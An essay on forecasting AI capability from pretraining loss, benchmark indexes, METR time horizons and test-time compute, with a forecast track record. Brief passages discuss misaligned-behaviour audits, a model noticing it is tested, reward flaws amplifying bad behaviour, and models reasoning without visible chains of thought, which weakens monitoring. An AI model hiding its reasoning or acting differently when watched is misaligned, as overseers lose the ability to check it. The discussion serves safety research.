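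Suppose that before 2026, better base models added 3 points a year to a capability index and better use of output tokens added 12. If the two contributions then swapped, pretraining loss would fall much faster while the index kept rising by 15 points a year. It is a little suspicious that the two changes would have to cancel so closely, although noise in the index could hide an imperfect match. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis in a note that has had less review than its full reports.

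### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan replied on 4 December with the losses of Anthropic's models. The figures here and in the next table come from 机器之心. Some also appear in a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), and the two sources agree to within rounding.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
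| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic also used its own code as the test, so its lower numbers don't mean its models are better than OpenAI's. At most, the slopes can be compared.

The pretraining loss of Anthropic's models fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.025 a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model, it fell by about 0.043 a year. The released models alone show some acceleration, and the unreleased ones make it look larger. The unreleased August model had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2, which came out later. A chart that dates some models by when the company had them and others by their release will look steeper at the end than it should.

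These are rough rates from a few pairs of models. According to Techkoll, METR itself says Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's stayed relatively flat.

### Same loss, different capability

To compare loss with capability, Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the underlying method. They assume that

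$$\text{score} = \sigma\left(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common still get comparable capability values, because scores from other models link their benchmarks.

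According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the research group, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with those of the public index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, while the public index depends more on mathematics at the top end.

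The last column of this table gives Ho and colleagues' estimates from public data, on their original scale:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 1.97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |
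| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |

(Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

The two indexes rank the models in the same order within each company. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, if GPT-4o scored 50 percent on a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 3, GPT-4.5 would score 72 percent, o1 82 percent and o3 90 percent.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o both answer without a long chain of thought. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its index is 10 points higher, so loss does seem to indicate capability when the later training is similar. But o3 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 even though its loss is 0.026 higher.

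These comparisons can't separate reinforcement learning from test-time compute, because each index measures the finished model while it uses its chain of thought. Ho and colleagues' figures for o1 and o3 are for high reasoning settings, and their figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is for the model when allowed 64,000 tokens of thinking. The gain of 2.9 points on Anthropic's index from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet is easier to interpret, since neither model had a separate thinking mode.

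The mismatch persists in newer models. Anthropic's unreleased August model has a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 versus 0.243) but also a lower index (175.8 versus 177.4).

Reinforcement learning may also improve some abilities much more than others. Pachocki writes that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a jump in capability on three measures, along with a rate of improvement two to three times as fast as before. All three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where programs can easily check answers. A fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows models five attempts to write working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it could have missed a change.

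The timing is further evidence that loss and capability can change independently. Epoch AI estimates that the best public index score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, attributes this to OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's models had a similar acceleration only in late 2025, perhaps because reinforcement learning had the same effect on them later. On this account, OpenAI's capabilities accelerated while its loss was nearly flat, and when its loss began to fall sharply in 2026, the index's trend did not change again.

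### Should developers limit pretraining loss?

Pachocki published the curve partly to support a proposal for pacing AI development. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. As 机器之心 summarises the case, loss condenses broad ability into one number, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and may give early warning of abilities that have not yet shown up in any test. Developers can also measure it before the reinforcement learning stage, which may bring risks of its own.

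Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and that developers can use it to forecast how capable a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks using loss as a limit has three drawbacks, the first of which is that it misses gains from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Developers could also make the loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training. Customers pay for the finished model, so a poor loss figure would not reduce sales. Once companies had a reason to manage the figure, forecasters and other outsiders could learn less from it about the companies' models.

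Kaplan's last objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which can amplify bad behaviour if the reward is flawed. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, the average score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 as the base models got stronger. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. Pachocki, by contrast, worries that stronger base models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to monitor.

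### Training compute as a guide to capability

Kaplan thinks total training compute is a much worse guide to capability than loss, because better methods have driven most recent progress. He suggests that a developer could stay among the leaders without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, though he adds that companies still need compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as their threshold for the most advanced models, according to 机器之心, so a capable model could fall below it.

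If training compute, approximately 6ND, stays near a fixed ceiling, a developer can add tokens only by making the model smaller. Further large gains would then have to come mainly from better methods and better text, which Patel and Han found to be the larger source of improvement in their small models.

### Test-time gains beyond the range used in training

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes between gains from test-time compute up to the amount a model used per task in training and gains beyond that amount. Suppose a model never wrote more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task during reinforcement learning. An early reasoning model would improve as users let it write up to that limit, then stop improving. A newer one might keep improving at a million tokens or more, despite never having been trained at that length. Tillman calls improvement beyond the training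 length compute extrapolation, and believes that AI companies began to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields.

A single unusually long training task shouldn't move the boundary, since a model learns little from one example. Tillman therefore sets it at the amount of computation per task, N, such that tasks using no more than N account for 99 percent of all training compute. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope, p, compares progress beyond N with what the earlier trend would predict:

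$$\text{performance at } x = f(N) + p\,\left[f(x) - f(N)\right]$$

Here x is an amount of computation greater than N, and f is the curve fitted to performance below N. Take three invented models that all score 50 percent at N and had been gaining 10 points with each tenfold increase:

| Computation per task | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
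| 10 N | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| 100 N | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| 1,000 N | 50 | 65 | 80 |

A benchmark run that stops at N gives all three models the same score. That score is the best the first model can do, which an evaluator can confirm by running it with a little more computation. For the other two, it is only their score at N. To learn what they could do with a thousand times more computation, an evaluator has to either run them with that much or extrapolate.

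Running a whole benchmark at 1,000 N can be too expensive to be practical. If a task costs $10 at N, it costs $10,000 at 1,000 N, and a benchmark of 500 such tasks would cost $5 million. Someone with one very valuable problem might still spend $10,000 on it. A model in use can therefore solve problems that its published scores would not suggest it could, which is why Tillman thinks compute extrapolation makes it much harder to test for dangerous capabilities.

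The size of the effect probably varies by field. Tillman expects higher ceilings in mathematics and computer security, where a model can check its progress, than in work where small improvements are hard to recognise. He also expects better context management and more agents working together to raise both the ceiling and the slope. Long context windows and good notes may therefore matter partly because they let a model make progress on one task for longer.

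Comparisons between companies have a similar problem. On Anthropic's index, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4, but Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and the OpenAI model in a public one. That difference in configuration could easily account for the 3-point gap.

### What a forecast from tokens leaves out

The pretraining losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are within 0.002 of each other. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how many tokens GPT-4o would train on, and could convert tokens to loss and loss to a capability score without error, would have predicted almost the same score for all three. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o3 is 0.74 units ahead of GPT-4o. They estimate that the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so the forecast for o3 would have missed about 16 months of progress at that rate.

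A fixed allowance for later training wouldn't correct a forecast based on pretraining loss, because the gains vary. The gap between models with nearly equal loss was 10.5 points for the three Claude Sonnet models and 22 points for GPT-4o and o3. If METR's hypothesis about output tokens is right, the contribution of later training also changes over time.

A better forecast would need to include how much reinforcement learning a developer plans, on what kinds of task, and how much computation users will use on each problem. A model's count of pretraining tokens excludes the text it writes during reinforcement learning, and, as Tillman notes, people outside the companies don't know how much computation models use per task in training.

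## Extending benchmark trends into the future

Many forecasters plot past models' benchmark scores by release date and extend a line through the best ones, without using training tokens or loss. This method needs no undisclosed training details, and it includes gains from reinforcement learning and test-time compute that pretraining loss does not reflect. But it works only if the trend continues and better models still score measurably higher on the benchmark.

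A benchmark can saturate very quickly. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to the Chinese news outlet QbitAI, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A straight line through those two scores passes 100 percent within two weeks of the second, but the next model can gain at most 2.4 points, however good it is.

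### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts many benchmarks on one scale, so the record of AI progress can continue after any one of them saturates. It uses the formula from the previous section, in which a score depends on the model's ability and on the benchmark's difficulty and slope.

Take an invented example with an old test of difficulty 0 and a new one of difficulty 2, both with a slope of 2:

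| Model | Ability | Score on the old test | Score on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50 percent | 2 percent |
| B | 1 | 88 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 98 | 50 |
| D | 3 | 99.8 | 88 |

The old test hardly distinguishes C from D, but the new one separates them by 38 points. B and C have scores on both tests, which show how much harder the new one is. That makes it possible to compare A with D even if A has a score only on the old test and D only on the new one.

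Ho and colleagues estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. They started every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them to reduce the squared errors in the predicted scores. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so they fixed the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old common-sense test. Epoch AI's public index rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These models are at 1.81 and 2.65 on the original scale, so one original unit equals about 24 points on the index.

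The index is least reliable for the newest and hardest tests. Almost every model still scores near zero on them, and Ho and colleagues suspect that this makes their method overestimate the tests' difficulty. If so, a forecaster who relied on those estimates would overestimate how long models will take to master the tests. It's also uncertain whether a one-point gain represents the same improvement at 170 as at 120. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units.

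### A projection to October 2028

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the models that had the highest ability at release. Its slope is the 0.55 units a year given earlier, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extended for three years, the line reaches about 4.4 units in October 2028, equivalent to roughly three more improvements the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. (The paper gives the three-year rise as 1.65 units in one place and 1.8 in another.)

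To make 4.4 units easier to interpret, they converted it into METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Among models with both measurements, this formula fitted well:

$$\text{time horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

C is the model's ability. The paper gives a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. It seems to count all 168 hours in a week. For exactly 4.4 units, the formula gives about 1,900 hours, or 48 working weeks of 40 hours.

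The interval is too narrow. Over three years, slopes of 0.45 and 0.67 lead to abilities 0.66 units apart, which the formula converts to an 11-fold difference in time horizon. That difference equals the full width of the published interval, which leaves no room for errors in the conversion or a change in the trend. The conversion is a big assumption, since the longest horizons available when it was fitted were a few hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared similar conversions with what companies report about their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

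Ho and colleagues also ran a backtest, hiding all data after early September 2024 and forecasting the following year. The forecast was slightly too low. They had deliberately made the test hard by placing the cutoff just before reasoning models arrived, and every model that set a record after it was a reasoning model.

The real projection has also been too low so far. It gives about 3.3 units for November 2026, or 166 points on the public index. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 that month, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. The projection does not reach 174 until about seven months later.

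### When the slope changes

Epoch AI fitted a single line and a line with one bend to the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The bent line fitted best with the bend in April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90 percent intervals are 6 to 11 points a year before the bend and 13 to 18 after it. Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 resampled versions of the data, and the bent line did better in 80 to 90 percent of them, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised its extra constants.

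The next table extends both rates from three different starting points to November 2026, when the record was 174:

| Starting point | Starting score | Projection at 8.3 points a year | Projection at 15.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 136.4 | 154 | 170 |
| o1, December 2024 | 142.3 | 158 | 172 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 154.0 | 162 | 169 |

A forecast made in September 2024 using the old rate would have been 20 points too low about two years later. Even the upper end of the 90 percent interval for the old slope gives only 160. With the new rate, the forecast is 4 points too low, and its interval of 164 to 175 includes the result. But in September 2024 the faster trend was only five months old, so nobody could have measured it well.

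All three projections at the faster rate fall 2 to 5 points short of 174. This might mean growth has sped up again, but a gap this small is weak evidence. The scores of individual models are uncertain by several points, and Epoch AI's estimates can change as new results come in.

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, where it usually detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months. But it also indicated an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none, so an early positive result is only a reason to look for other evidence.

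A one-time jump can also look like a change of slope. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replotted a METR chart of Anthropic's models, whose recent trend METR had put at 29 points a year. A jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fit the data quite well. Forecasts based on the two explanations move further apart every month, because a jump doesn't repeat.

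### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

METR's time horizon avoids abstract units by measuring difficulty in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the difficulty is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its results:

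$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\left(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\right)$$

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success.

GPT-5's horizon at 50 percent success was 2 hours and 17 minutes. At 80 percent success it was only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a forum thread by the pseudonymous tdo. The curve through those two points gives GPT-5 about a 26 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task. These horizons measure how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster.

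These are some of METR's measurements. Epoch AI's data include the first four, and the last comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*:

| Model | Date | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 2 to 10 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.5 hours | 0.8 to 2.7 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20 hours |
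| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The upper end of GPT-5's interval is about four times the lower end, and for Opus 4.6 it is more than twelve times. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model fails, and it was running out of them. The tests had only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR also has to estimate human completion times, instead of measuring them, more often for the longest tasks. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

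METR added much longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But if the human times were all too long or too short by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, which would move the trend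 line up or down without changing its slope. An error in only the long tasks' times could change the slope, for example if METR gave those tasks to faster workers, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check for this.

Multiplying the human time for a task by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for a model, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fits a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI, and finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain part of the apparent speed-up in those years but can't explain why horizons have kept growing fast since then.

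The choice of doubling time soon matters more than any of this. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. Suppose the current horizon is one 40-hour week:

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 working weeks | 11 working weeks |
| 3.6 months | 10 working weeks | 102 working weeks |

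Extrapolating the longer-run rate gives a project of about three months, and extrapolating the recent rate gives one of about two years. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's early 2026 revision, predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending and could no longer grow so quickly. By November 2026, METR's figures showed no sign of this.

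### Six ways to forecast a benchmark

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compared how well six methods predict benchmark scores. Each method starts from either a model's training compute or its release date, then predicts the score directly or by first predicting a general measure of ability. One such measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The other was a weighted combination of benchmark scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the difference between models as possible.

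For the backtest they sorted 38 models by date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. These are the typical errors, in percentage points, for the best models across six benchmarks:

| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
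| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date with the combined score did best, but many leading models lacked the scores it required, so Pimpale and colleagues used release date with the Elo rating for their real forecasts. Errors of 8 to 10 points are large for a backtest in which some prediction periods lasted only two months, and the real forecasts reached almost a year ahead.

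The main one was for SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix real problems in open-source software. Scores depend greatly on the agent, the program that gives the model tools and manages its work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the problems with the researchers' simple agent and 62 percent with the best public one. They therefore made two forecasts for the start of 2026: about 55 percent for simple agents and 85 percent for the best. (Another part of the paper gives 54 and 87.)

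The high forecast was slightly too high. Anthropic reported 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and scores stayed close to that level for the next few months. The formula assumes that a perfect model would score 100 percent, which may have contributed to the error. Ho and colleagues point out that faulty questions can limit how high models score on a benchmark.

The low forecast was much too low. With mini-SWE-agent, a minimal agent that can only type commands, the best models of late 2025 solved about 74 percent of the tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted their curves mostly to models from before reasoning training, and had warned that the forecasts might be too cautious for this reason. The gap between simple and elaborate agents also shrank, from 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 7. The two forecasts, made from the same data, missed in opposite directions because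 the models came to depend less on the software around them.

### How other forecasts turned out

In August 2021, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores as of June 2022 on the MMLU exam questions and on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecasters expected 57 percent on MMLU, and the result was 68. On MATH they expected 13 percent, up from about 7, and the result was 50. They hadn't expected a MATH score that high until 2025.

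Some forecasts have been too high. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August that year. A commenter in tdo's thread put the actual figure at about 75 percent. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) describes arguments that companies would quickly scale up reinforcement learning, which had made an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025 seem plausible. GPT-5 reached 2.3 hours that month, and the first model in the table above to pass eight hours came out six months later.

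In 2026, by contrast, the errors have mostly been forecasts that were too low. In January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By November the reported horizon had reached a working week of about 40 hours, though on a revised set of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model can probably do tasks of 15 to 40 minutes without writing out any reasoning. The same researchers had earlier predicted, from data up to April 2026, that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

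| What was forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 13 percent | 50 percent |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57 percent | 68 percent |
| SWE-bench Verified, August 2025 | 85 percent | about 75 percent |
| SWE-bench Verified, early 2026, best agents | 85 percent | about 81 percent |
| SWE-bench Verified, early 2026, simple agents | 55 percent | about 74 percent |
| Software time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | about 40 hours by November |
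| Time horizon without written reasoning | 7 minutes by 2028 | probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026 |

These cases aren't a random sample, since people write about forecasts that missed. Still, the worst errors were forecasts that were too low, and several came just before a new training method improved scores faster than the old trend. The forecasts that were too high mostly assumed an acceleration that came later or was weaker than expected. Adding a fixed correction for past pessimism would have made those forecasts worse, while a wider interval would have helped with both kinds of error.

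### What a confidence interval leaves out

How much wider should the interval be? A forecast from a benchmark trend can go wrong in at least seven ways:

| Source of uncertainty | Example |
|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Only 17 record-setting models determine the index's trend from 2021 to 2025, and each score is uncertain |
| Choice of curve | A straight line and a steadily steepening curve can fit the same scores |
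| Change of trend | The index's growth nearly doubled in 2024 |
| Changing inputs | Spending on compute could slow down, or AI could speed up research |
| Choice of benchmarks | An index made mostly of mathematics may rise faster than one made of office work |
| Revised tests | METR has changed its set of tasks more than once |
| How hard evaluators try to draw out ability | One model solved 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified with one agent and 62 percent with another |

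An ordinary confidence interval covers only the first row. The calculation assumes that the curve is right, that it will continue, and that every score measures the same thing in the same way. Epoch AI's intervals for the bend also include uncertainty about when the past change happened, but they don't allow for another change.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) provides evidence about the last three rows. Costa audited the public data behind AI forecasts up to 12 August 2026, using a selected set of 62 models and 12 benchmark versions.

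Of 71 measurements in the audit, 52 came from METR's time horizon work, which made the collection less diverse than one split evenly between two sources. Costa chose models partly because they had the data needed to relate compute to time horizons, so METR's share would differ in another sample. If METR's tasks favour recent models, all 52 measurements share that bias, and collecting more of them won't remove it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as self-driving and general computer use, and found similarly exponential growth but very different horizons. Ho and colleagues point out a related problem with the index, where splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on every model's score.

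Revising a test can change the apparent speed of progress. In January 2026, METR moved to a version of its test with more tasks, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14 (METR, 2026). Costa compared the seven models in the audit that had results from both versions. A doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, and an eightfold increase corresponded to about a twelvefold one. Someone who joined the old and new results without adjusting them could mistake the effect of the revision for a speedup in progress. With only seven models, the size of the effect is uncertain, and the data are barely compatible with almost no effect. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10 percent distortion would take about 31 models tested on both versions.

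Evaluators' effort is harder to quantify, because many published scores come without full details of the agent, the tools and the amount of computation allowed. Costa argues that a score describes the model together with all of these, and cites evidence that a fixed computation budget can change which of two models scores higher. If evaluators learn to get more out of models each year, the trend includes the evaluators' progress as well as the models'. The trend can also understate a new model's ability if that model can use far more computation than the test allows.

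Costa recommends retesting a few open-weight models whenever a benchmark changes and publishing scores at several levels of computation. The trend could still bend again, but forecasters could at least distinguish a bend from a change in how capability is measured.

### Why dates can't isolate tokens or window length

Even if the trend continued exactly as before, a forecaster couldn't use it to work out what ten times more training text would do, because text was only one of many things that changed as the scores rose.

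In this invented case, training tokens grow tenfold every five years and context windows grow tenfold every year. The index rises by 15 points a year, and three explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | Gain from ten times more tokens | Gain from a ten times longer window | Gain per year from everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly text | 50 points | 0 points | 5 points |
| Mostly window length | 0 | 10 | 5 |
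| Mostly other improvements | 5 | 2 | 12 |

In the first row, tokens grow by a fifth of an order of magnitude each year, which adds 10 points, and everything else adds 5. The other rows also total 15 points a year. If all the inputs keep growing at the same rates, all three explanations give the same forecast, so more years of such growth wouldn't help to choose between them. But if a developer uses ten times more text and changes nothing else, the predicted gains are 50, 0 and 5 points, respectively.

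Release date was a better predictor than training compute in most of Pimpale and colleagues' tests, perhaps because it stands in for compute, training text, training methods and everything else that improved along with them. For the same reason, it can't show which of these improvements caused the gains in capability.

The limited public data make it hard to improve these forecasts. In Costa's audit, only seven of the 62 models had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their compute, and none of the open-weight models in the sample had a time horizon. Even for those seven, the relationship between training compute and time horizon could instead be due to better methods, better training text and more test-time compute.

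To isolate the effect of one input, researchers need to compare models that differ only in that input. Ho and colleagues tried to do this for training compute by comparing models within each generation of Meta's Llama, which share a training recipe. On average, ten times more compute added about 0.39 units, or roughly eight months of progress at the overall rate. Estimates for the three generations ranged from 0.28 to 0.46. But within a generation, Meta mostly varied the size of the model and kept the number of tokens about the same, so researchers can learn little from this comparison about the value of more text.

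DeepSeek achieved a higher benchmark score without additional pretraining tokens. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 136.5 on Epoch AI's index, and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, built on the same pretraining run, scored 141.7. The difference equals about four months of progress at the recent rate, though the uncertainty in the two scores is nearly as large as the difference.

The leading developers have kept their context windows near a million tokens since April 2025, but the record score on the index rose from about 147 to 174 between then and November 2026. Longer advertised windows can't explain that rise. Better use of the existing window might explain some of it, since effective context length grew at least 64-fold over much of the same period.

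## Estimating human-level AI from the loss curve

The Direct Approach, which Barnett and Besiroglu published in 2023, tries to forecast human-level AI from a scaling law, without using benchmarks. It estimates how much compute a developer would need to train a model whose scientific papers an expert couldn't tell from a human's, and then estimates when developers could afford that much. The target is transformative AI, which Epoch AI defines as AI that, if widely used, would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

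In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023), Barnett sums up the central idea as "indistinguishability implies competence". A judge could use any defect in a model's papers, such as weak reasoning, to tell them from human papers, so papers that no judge can tell apart have no such defect. The method asks whether a long piece of the model's writing could pass for a person's, which has little to do with whether the model guesses the next word as well as a person does.

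### From loss to evidence

In the Chinchilla formula, the loss has a floor, E, and a reducible part that shrinks with training. Suppose E is the true unpredictability of human text. If p is the probability that a human writer uses a given token next, and q is the probability the model gives it, then

$$L - E = \sum p\ln\frac{1}{q} - \sum p\ln\frac{1}{p} = \sum p\ln\frac{p}{q}$$

The last expression is the divergence between the model's text and human text. It is also the average evidence, in nats per token, that a judge trying to tell the two apart gets from human text.

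Suppose a human writer would use "big" 60 percent of the time and "large" 40 percent, while the model gives each 50 percent. Seeing "big" multiplies the judge's odds that a human is writing by 1.2, which raises the log-odds by 0.18 nats. Seeing "large" multiplies the odds by 0.8, which lowers the log-odds by 0.22 nats. When a human is writing, the log-odds rise by an average of 0.02 nats per word, so the evidence drifts towards the right answer even though some words count against it.

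A judge who starts with even odds therefore needs about this many tokens:

$$\text{tokens} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{odds})}{L - E}$$

Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 460 tokens at 0.01 nats per token, and about 4,600 at 0.001 nats. If the judge needs more tokens than a scientific paper contains, the model could in principle do the writer's work.

Tokens in real text depend on one another. Barnett and Besiroglu deal with this by assuming that language is ergodic, which roughly means that a single sample is representative of the whole if it is long enough.

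### How much compute would it take?

The formula describes an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely each token is under both hypotheses. Human judges need more tokens, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the number by a slowdown factor. Epoch AI's staff estimated this factor in an internal poll, with a median of 53 and a 15th-to-85th percentile range of about 10 to 290. Barnett and Besiroglu call it perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

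In *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, Liu (2024) tried to estimate from data how much more slowly human judges gather evidence than an ideal judge. In an online game called "Human or Not?", players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person. They were right 60 to 70 percent of the time after reading roughly 30 to 50 tokens, which corresponds to 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. Liu calculated that an ideal judge would get 0.14 nats per token from GPT-4, so the players were 5 to 14 times slower. The estimate is rough because the game used several models and the players could ask questions.

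Liu also gives the reducible loss for a model that divides its compute between parameters and tokens in the best ratio:

$$L - E = \frac{1070}{C^{0.154}}$$

With the small exponent, doubling the length of text that can pass takes about 90 times as much compute, and a tenfold increase takes about 3 million times as much. The next table gives the compute needed under both the published Chinchilla constants and Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, when the slowdown is 50 and the judge wants odds of 10 to 1.

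| Length that must pass | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens | 3 × 10³⁰ operations | 3 × 10²⁸ operations |
| 20,000 tokens | 2 × 10³⁴ | 7 × 10³¹ |
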